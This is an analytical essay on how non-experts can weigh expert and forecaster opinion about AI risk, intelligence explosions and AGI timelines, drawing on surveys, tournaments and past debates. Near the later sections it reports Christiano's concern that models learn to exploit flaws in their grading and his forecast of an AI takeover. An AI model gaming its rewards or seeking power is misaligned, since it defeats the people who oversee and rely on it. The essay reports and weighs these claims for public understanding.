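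Outsiders have misjudged computers before. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Alan Bundy recalls the missile defence system that President Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. It would have had to detect and destroy Soviet missiles within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese.

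However, Bundy's own forecast now looks wrong. He expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems for the foreseeable future, like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. In 2026, a single leading model can write software, prove theorems and explain a tax form.

The best evidence for the charge is the 2009 panel that Eric Horvitz co-chaired for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. One group on the panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, nearly all of them computer scientists. But Horvitz and Selman don't estimate how probable these outcomes are, and they give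 hardly any argument that the probability is low. Some panelists even wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about the probability of one before defining it.

About five years later Bart Selman, the other co-chair, recalled in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. He added that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks, and that many researchers had moved away from them.

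### The researchers who shared the worry

In 2015, Scott Alexander answered the press coverage with a list of AI researchers who took the singularity or the danger seriously. He included only senior professors and well-respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements on the subject. He complained that people kept raising the standard for who counted as an expert. In 2007 they had told him to come back when anyone besides internet cranks believed in the risk, and once Hawking and Gates did, they wanted AI researchers.

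The list had ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good. Among them were Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. David McAllester, who had sat on the 2009 panel, was also on the list. He considered it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

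This refutes the claim that only outsiders were worried, but it doesn't show that many AI researchers were. Ten names don't establish what proportion of researchers were worried, and Alexander accepted statements that a singularity was coming as well as statements that it would be dangerous. Moravec, for instance, expected robots to replace humanity and welcomed it. Hutter thought that computing speed would explode but that intelligence might not.

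Alexander also argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off but still wanted people to design precautions. The leading advocates of caution, according to Alexander, wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem and did not want to ban AI research. The camps have since divided over calls for a worldwide ban, and a researcher's support for modest precautions in 2015 does not amount to support for one.

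### What a reader who cannot check the argument should do

A natural reply to the outsider charge is that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. If Hawking offers a valid proof, his lack of a computer science degree doesn't make it invalid. Once someone has checked every line of a proof, finding out that its author is a professor gives them no further reason to accept it.

Most readers have not checked every line, though, and in this dispute they often can't. Anyone who remembers some algebra can confirm that Bostrom's formula reaches infinity if each improvement makes the next one easier. But whether improvements do become easier is a question about AI research, and a layperson has to take somebody's word for the answer. For such a reader, the speaker's training is evidence, weaker than a good look at the argument would provide but possibly the only evidence available.

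In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things laypeople can consider when choosing between experts who contradict each other: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

Even a reader who does not fully understand experts' arguments can use them to judge who knows more. Suppose one expert answers every objection and her rival never answers hers. The reader may not be able to tell whether her answers are correct, but can reasonably take the pattern as a sign that she knows more. Goldman warns that this inference needs care, because a practised debater can sound better informed than he is.

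Judging the speaker can also lead to mistakes. Calo remarks in a footnote that Bostrom must be wrong about something, because Bostrom argues both that AI might kill everyone and that we probably live in a simulation run by our descendants. But the two positions are consistent, because Bostrom argues in his simulation paper only that at least one of three claims is true, and one of them is that humanity will very probably die out before it can run such simulations.

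Counting experts is risky if they copy one another. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not, and a reader initially gives the danger a 1 percent probability. One alarmed researcher raises this to about 2 percent. Ten who reached their views independently raise it to about 91 percent, but if nine of them are repeating the tenth, it stays at about 2 percent. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general. For example, a follower who is good at choosing leaders provides some evidence even by copying one.

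AI researchers on both sides read the same papers and talk to one another, so the opinions of ten of them provide more evidence than one independent opinion but less than ten independent opinions would. This applies to both the 2009 panel and Alexander's list.

Writing on Econlib in 2017, the economist Scott Sumner noted that journalists could produce one long list of very clever people who feared AI and another of very clever people who did not. He knew from economics that such a split usually means nobody knows enough to say who is right, and he found that worrying when the question is human extinction. The split is an equally good reason to reject very low and very high estimates of the risk. The lists also don't show how many people on each side were left out.

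*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably reach better-justified judgements in the way Goldman proposes. That doubt may be justified when rival experts are closely matched, but some cases are easier to judge.

### Kruel's question in 2010

Alexander Kruel, a German layperson who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, donated to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) but did not know whether to believe its claims. In 2010 he publicly asked what grounds there were for them in a post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which drew more than 500 comments. He could follow much of the reasoning, but he could not tell whether it rested on evidence or was a "castle in the air", a set of estimates that supported only one another. He saw no peer review or third-party examination. He also wondered why people like Vinge, Hanson and the AI pioneer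 Marvin Minsky were not doing everything they could to warn the world if the danger was so great.

Yudkowsky, who was busy preparing for a conference, replied quickly and at length. He made several points:

- Kruel should read the debate with Hanson about whether one AI could race ahead, along with several long series of posts.
- Difficulty in judging a claim belongs in the probability one gives it. "Suspending judgment is not a realistic policy."
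- Scientists gain no prestige from reviewing very long arguments by outsiders, so the lack of peer review was no surprise.
- Good reasoning is very rare. With enough reading, Kruel would either come to sense its quality or be able to follow the arguments well enough to stop worrying about who disagreed.

Yudkowsky was right that a person with money to give has to act on some estimate. But telling someone to express his doubts as a probability doesn't tell him what the probability is, and Kruel had asked where the Institute's own numbers came from. The remark about prestige explains the missing reviews equally well whether the arguments were good or bad, so it should not have changed Kruel's mind. The followers of Goldman's guru would also report a strong sense that his reasoning was better than anything they had read before.

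Kruel answered that if somebody had coherent arguments that a particle collider might destroy the universe, he would ask physicists who had no connection with that person, and would not be satisfied with "do you have better data than me?" Another commenter objected that nobody could sensibly demand an experiment that might destroy the world, so Kruel would have to accept reasoning from known physics. The objection is fair, but Kruel could still ask for somebody independent to check the reasoning.

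Yudkowsky also said that most of his predictions were "antipredictions", claims that sound bold only because people start from an unjustified assumption. One example is that most possible minds don't share human values, so an AI probably won't either unless someone takes great care. But engineers build systems that customers want, and train today's systems on human writing, so they aren't picking at random from all possible minds. We need evidence to learn how much this helps, since we can't work it out by counting possible minds.

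A commenter had a better answer to the point about other thinkers' silence. Chalmers considered an intelligence explosion quite likely, but he had not said so publicly until he was invited to a conference on the singularity, and he described a stigma around the subject. Others may therefore be silent out of embarrassment as well as disagreement.

Yudkowsky apologized when he learned that Kruel was a donor. He had assumed Kruel was looking for an excuse to do nothing, and said he gave such posts much more consideration when they came from people who helped. So even Yudkowsky, who wanted readers to judge arguments on their merits, was judging Kruel's questions partly by who asked them.

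The table applies Goldman's list to what Kruel had in front of him and to what a reader has now.

| Kind of evidence | August 2010 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Very long blog posts, and a debate in which Hanson answered back | Formal models with assumptions that both sides can dispute |
| Other experts | A panel of leading AI researchers had just been sceptical | Leading AI researchers on both sides |
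| Credentials | The main advocate had no degree | Advocates include winners of computing's highest award |
| Interests | The Institute was asking for donations | Nearly everyone involved has something to gain or lose |
| Record | Good's dated predictions had failed | AI has improved very fast, but there has been no superintelligence |

On this evidence, Kruel was right to hold back in 2010, even if the people he doubted turn out to be right about the danger. A reader who applied the same tests today would have to take the warnings much more seriously.

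### Which experts, for which premise

Who counts as an expert has no single answer, because the case for caution combines claims from several fields. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, call questions that span fields "hybridized". They also describe what can go wrong when experts leave their own field, as when the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Linus Pauling promoted vitamin C for benefits that medical experts denied.

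| Premise | Expertise it needs most | What experience of building AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will match human researchers soon | Building AI systems, forecasting technology | A great deal on what is possible, less on dates |
| Their progress will then speed itself up | Economics of growth and research | Data on how much AI helps researchers |
| People could lose control of them | Testing AI systems, theory of goals and incentives | A great deal for existing systems, less for future ones |
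| A small or unknown chance justifies action | Decision theory, ethics, risk analysis | Very little |
| A particular measure would help | Law, economics, international relations | Knowledge of what inspectors could detect |

LeCun was speaking about his own subject when he told Popular Science that human-level AI was a very difficult goal, so a layperson in 2015 had good reason to listen. Calo also credits him with the remark that computers do not have testosterone, meaning that intelligence need not bring a desire to dominate. That is a claim about what goals lead machines to do. Bostrom's argument about goals and resources does not assume such a desire, and LeCun's skill at building neural networks gives him no special authority on whether that argument works.

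Hawking knew no more about machine learning than many other physicists, and his fame shouldn't have counted for much on any row of the table. Bostrom's training in philosophy is relevant to whether a small chance justifies action, but it gave him little advantage in predicting hardware or software. Thorstad, a sceptic, is also a philosopher. A reader who ignored everyone without work experience in AI would have to ignore his objections to the growth argument, which are some of the best available, and the economists' evidence that ideas get harder to find.

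*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, responds to Ballantyne (2019), who examined the problem of experts judging matters outside their field. The post asks who decides which field owns a question, and adds that outsiders may benefit a subject. Computer scientists could claim the singularity as theirs because it involves computers, but economists have studied for decades whether research speeds up when there are more researchers.

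*Mind the guardrails*, by Levy and Varley, offers a sensible rule for outsiders. People without expertise in a field may be justified in judging its evidence, provided they have relevant skills and a good sense of whom to defer to and when. A philosopher who takes figures on chips from chip engineers and then examines what follows from them passes this test. So does an engineer who consults the literature on decision theory before declaring a 1 percent risk too small to worry about.

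Even within their field, experts deserve deference only on questions they answer better than other people do. Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgement is evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. AI researchers clearly are when explaining why a model fails to learn. Selman's remark about neural networks suggests that researchers have less of an advantage when predicting where their field will go. Russell liked to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

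### Who has an interest in the answer

People who build AI know more about it than others do, but they also have more to lose if the public decides that it is dangerous. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reports that in 2015 Bengio worried that "fear-mongering" might turn away investors and students or even lead unstable people to attack researchers. LeCun had written that funders, disappointed after hype, had cut AI's funding four times in five decades.

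None of this shows that they were wrong, but it makes their reassurance weaker evidence. Sumner made this point when a reader told him to listen to people in the field, replying that he would expect people working in AI to be unworried "even if there were hidden dangers".

Whenever people have a motive to reassure, their warnings are stronger evidence than their reassurances. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI researcher with an interest in dismissing the danger would do so 90 percent of the time if it were not real and 80 percent of the time if it were. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real should lower that estimate only to 9 percent after hearing the researcher dismiss it, but raise it to about 18 percent after hearing him warn of it.

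Advocates of caution also have interests. The Singularity Institute relied on donations from people who shared its concerns, and the field of AI safety would shrink if the danger were imaginary. AI companies have mixed motives. A chief executive who warns that his product may soon be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and strict rules might burden smaller rivals more than his own company. Because his warning doesn't clearly go against his interest, it deserves less weight than one from a researcher with nothing to sell.

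### Researchers who changed their minds

By 2023 Bengio had changed sides. That year he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a short statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He said systems like ChatGPT had made him expect human-level AI much sooner. He also wrote on his website that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might be dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google the same year to speak freely about the risks.

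An expert who has changed his mind is a better witness than one who has always held the same view. Bengio knew the sceptics' arguments well and had made some of them himself. He also still had a reason to keep his old view, because a professor who calls his own subject a threat to humanity does not make it easier to fund. But people can also change their minds because of fashion, and a fair count would include anyone who moved the other way. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, signed neither document, so a layperson who looks only at awards will find winners on both sides.

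The reason an expert changed his mind matters. Bengio changed his because he learned that machines were becoming capable sooner than he had thought. That is strong evidence for the first premise in the table, on which he is about as expert as anyone. It is much weaker evidence that progress will speed itself up, and no evidence about whether a pause would work.

The latest warnings are about losing control of AI. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than people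 expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

Christiano knows the training method he is criticizing as well as anyone, so his account of how it goes wrong deserves a good deal of weight. Unlike Bengio, he is not speaking against his interest, since he has spent much of his career on AI safety. The step from models that cheat on tests to models that seize power within three years is a forecast, and skill at training models does not guarantee skill at forecasting. By November 2029 anyone, expert or not, will be able to see whether a takeover has happened. If it hasn't, that will count against him only to a degree, because he called the risk high, not certain.

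## How well experts and forecasters have judged the question

Christiano and Hinton speak only for themselves, and anyone who quotes them has chosen whom to quote. Surveys reduce that problem by putting the same questions to hundreds or thousands of specialists. The questions cover when machines will match people, whether they will then improve explosively, and whether the result will be a catastrophe. A specialist can expect human-level AI by 2035 and think an explosion unlikely, or fear extinction without expecting an explosion. News reports tend to lose these distinctions by summarizing the answers as "experts fear superintelligence".

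### When machines will match people

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, of whom 170 answered: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

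Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her teams write to people who have published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, sets a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom did, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Number who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
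|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | A random part of the same 2,778 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

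The last two rows ought to agree. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Yet the difference in wording alone changed the answer by 69 years. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the same thing happened in earlier surveys.

The answers also change quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the expected date moved 13 years earlier under one wording of the question and 48 years earlier under the other. Researchers were right to respond to new evidence, but an estimate that changes this much in about a year can't have been well supported.

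The 2047 estimate need not match any respondent's answer. Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement calls. Such choices can make a large difference. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the median year for an even chance was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000.

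### Whether an explosion would follow

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how likely it was that, once such a machine existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. Thirty years of steady progress could produce that result without an intelligence explosion, though people sometimes quote the 75 percent figure as support for one. The two-year figure is more relevant, and the most cited authors put it at only 5 percent.

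The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked three questions about an explosion:

- How likely is it that AI will be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching their level? The median was 10 percent.
- How likely is an explosive rise in the pace of technological improvement worldwide within the same two years? The median was 20 percent.
- How likely is it that a particular argument is broadly correct? The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. About half of those asked gave it at least a roughly even chance.

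AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the question about the argument, and about half of respondents again gave it at least a roughly even chance of being right. The three answers are compatible, since a researcher can find the argument plausible and still doubt that progress will be that fast. A tenfold acceleration would be an explosion in Chan and colleagues' weaker sense, but none of the questions was about a singularity in Thorstad's stronger sense.

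Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unpublished results, which is a reason to trust them more, but they may have joined because they already expected fast progress, and they often own shares. Twenty-five interviews can't show which of these factors explains the difference, and because the researchers were hand-picked, the 20 out of 25 figure is not an estimate of what the field thinks.

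### How likely a catastrophe is

Some specialists worried about machines taking over long before the recent warnings. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom quote. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual takeover called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

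In their own survey, Müller and Bostrom asked people to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The often-quoted result, that experts saw about a one in three chance of things going badly, adds 13 percent for "on balance bad" to 18 percent for existential catastrophe and combines groups that disagreed. The average for existential catastrophe was 24 percent among participants in the conferences on general intelligence, 8 percent among the most cited authors and 6 percent in the Greek association. For the most cited authors alone, the combined chance of the two bad outcomes was about one in five.

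The AI Impacts surveys ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the three versions used in 2023, each of which went to a random share of respondents:

- The probability that future AI advances will cause such an outcome.
- The probability that people's inability to control future advanced AI will cause it.
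- The probability that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years.

The median was 5 percent for the first and third versions and 10 percent for the second. The second should have been no higher than the others, because losing control of an AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but describing a specific cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. A fourth question, on "extremely bad" outcomes of human-level AI, also had a median of 5 percent. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

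Grace notes that these figures are not estimates of literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. They are also not estimates of the danger from a singularity, since AI might help someone build a devastating weapon without improving itself.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's argument about goals and resources. The experts who were least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas.

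Some unconcerned specialists might worry if they read more about the arguments, but their lack of concern could also explain why they haven't, since people who find a worry far-fetched seldom learn its terms. Still, a specialist who has never encountered an argument hasn't rejected it, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that the argument fails.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

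About two thirds of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had attended conferences that one or both of them had organized or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI who had spoken at one of these conferences, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the results would lean towards early dates. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, to see whether their views differed, but only three did, which was too few to tell.

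Grace was more careful about this. Her team's 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid respondents, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people already strongly worried about AI. But we don't know what the 85 percent who never took part would have said, and the invitation may have put off people who think speculating about the future is pointless.

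If the median answer is at least 5 percent, about half of the 2,778 respondents, or nearly 1,400 published AI researchers, answered 5 percent or more. Even if everyone who ignored the survey invitation would have answered zero, these 1,400 would far outnumber the ten researchers on Scott Alexander's 2015 list.

The wording of questions is the more serious problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent. It asked others to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was about 1 in 15 million. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* notes that the second estimate is 750,000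 times lower.

Grace doubts that the effect undermines her results, because a researcher who meant one in a million would presumably enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and those who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. This is a fair reply to the idea that people are rounding up, but a weaker one to the possibility that many of them have no definite number in mind until they are asked for one.

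The forum post mainly criticized a different survey. The institute had asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. It then reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report.

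### The record on dates

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. The experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of all the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Müller and Bostrom warn about this pattern, but the median in their own survey was about 27 years away, and the 2023 survey's median of 2047 was 24 years away.

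But specialists' forecasts have varied. Müller and Bostrom also reproduce a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference, which asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 answers, 50 were "more than 50 years" and another 50 were "never". In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted date has moved earlier, whereas it would move a year later every year if people always said "in 25 years". That suggests the researchers are responding to evidence, though not that their date is right.

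Experts did better at forecasting narrower milestones. The 2016 survey asked about 32 of them, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts in 2023 and found that the experts had been about right overall. But in December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, and AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

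### Superforecasters against specialists

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world events over a year or two. From June to October 2022, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes four stages of deliberation. The tournament offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

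The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. The tournament's organizers had hoped that months of argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but it did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

Nobody can score the extinction forecasts, but 38 shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that everyone underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

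| Result by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the specialists gave the four results together about 65 times as much probability as the other group did. If the questions were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally on the speed of AI progress should now favour the specialists by 65 to 1. But the questions are far from independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend explains all four results. If the results are counted as a single surprise of typical size, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, though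 even the specialists had thought three of the four results unlikely.

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group's estimate was 40 percent and the sceptical group's was 30 percent.

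Part of the disagreement is therefore about timing. A sceptic who thought the danger was real but centuries away, and who has since seen AI advance much faster than he expected, should now expect some of that risk to come sooner. But the participants did not expect events to settle much. The answer to one of the best test questions they could find, among those with an answer by 2030, would narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

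### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

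Todd predicted faster AI progress than most, but several of his forecasts were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

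Other forecasters got 2025 roughly right. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters' larger errors were still underestimates. They predicted 60 percent on computer use, where the result was 72.6 percent, and were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

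People who expected an explosion erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. Still, most other people were further off, and Todd rates the scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts available.

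Forecasters on all sides have also been too sure of themselves. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people to predict various results in 2027 by giving ranges they were 90 percent confident in. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them.

### From benchmarks to a singularity

A good record on benchmarks shows that a forecaster can judge how far a trend will run in a year or two. A singularity requires the growth rate itself to keep rising, and a forecaster who expected steady exponential growth could have predicted 2026 just as well as one who expected a hyperbola. The *AI 2027* scores are limited in the same way, because they cover only the lead-up to the explosion that the scenario describes, and it is too early to tell whether the explosion will happen.

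Benchmarks also don't measure most of what would make a singularity matter. By Todd's account, most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Expecting the world to go on much as before led superforecasters to underestimate AI's capabilities but to be right about its economic effects so far, and a judgement about transformation or extinction depends on both.

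Revenue is even less direct evidence on the question. It shows that customers find AI useful, which a company leader is well placed to foresee, but not whether the next model will make research easier to speed up, let alone whether people could control the results.

Expert opinion is therefore most useful on when machines will match people. Specialists have data, their shorter forecasts have been tested against events, and the errors of the last two years mostly underestimated progress. This favours dates earlier than the 2047 given in the 2023 survey, though any single year is a rough estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that when experts and superforecasters on its panel disagree, the experts usually predict more progress. Experience so far favours siding with the experts on AI progress.

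Expert opinion is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. The surveys justify treating one as a possibility that people who know the field take seriously, and they make near certainty either way hard to defend. But nobody has a record of predicting when a feedback loop will take off, and the researchers best placed to observe the returns on research effort work for the companies that would profit from an intelligence explosion.

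Estimates of the probability of extinction are too unstable to use in a calculation. The arithmetic mean of the follow-up study's 0.12 and 20 percent is about 10 percent. Their geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities that differ by large factors, is about 1.5 percent, so the choice of average changes the result more than sixfold. Yet even the sceptics' 0.12 percent is far above the limit that Price took from commercial flying, so the disagreement is no reason to stop investigating.

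Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a striking change from 2009, when the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public. The survey shows that many researchers would accept limits on their own field, but they have no special skill in predicting whether a slowdown would hold between rival countries.
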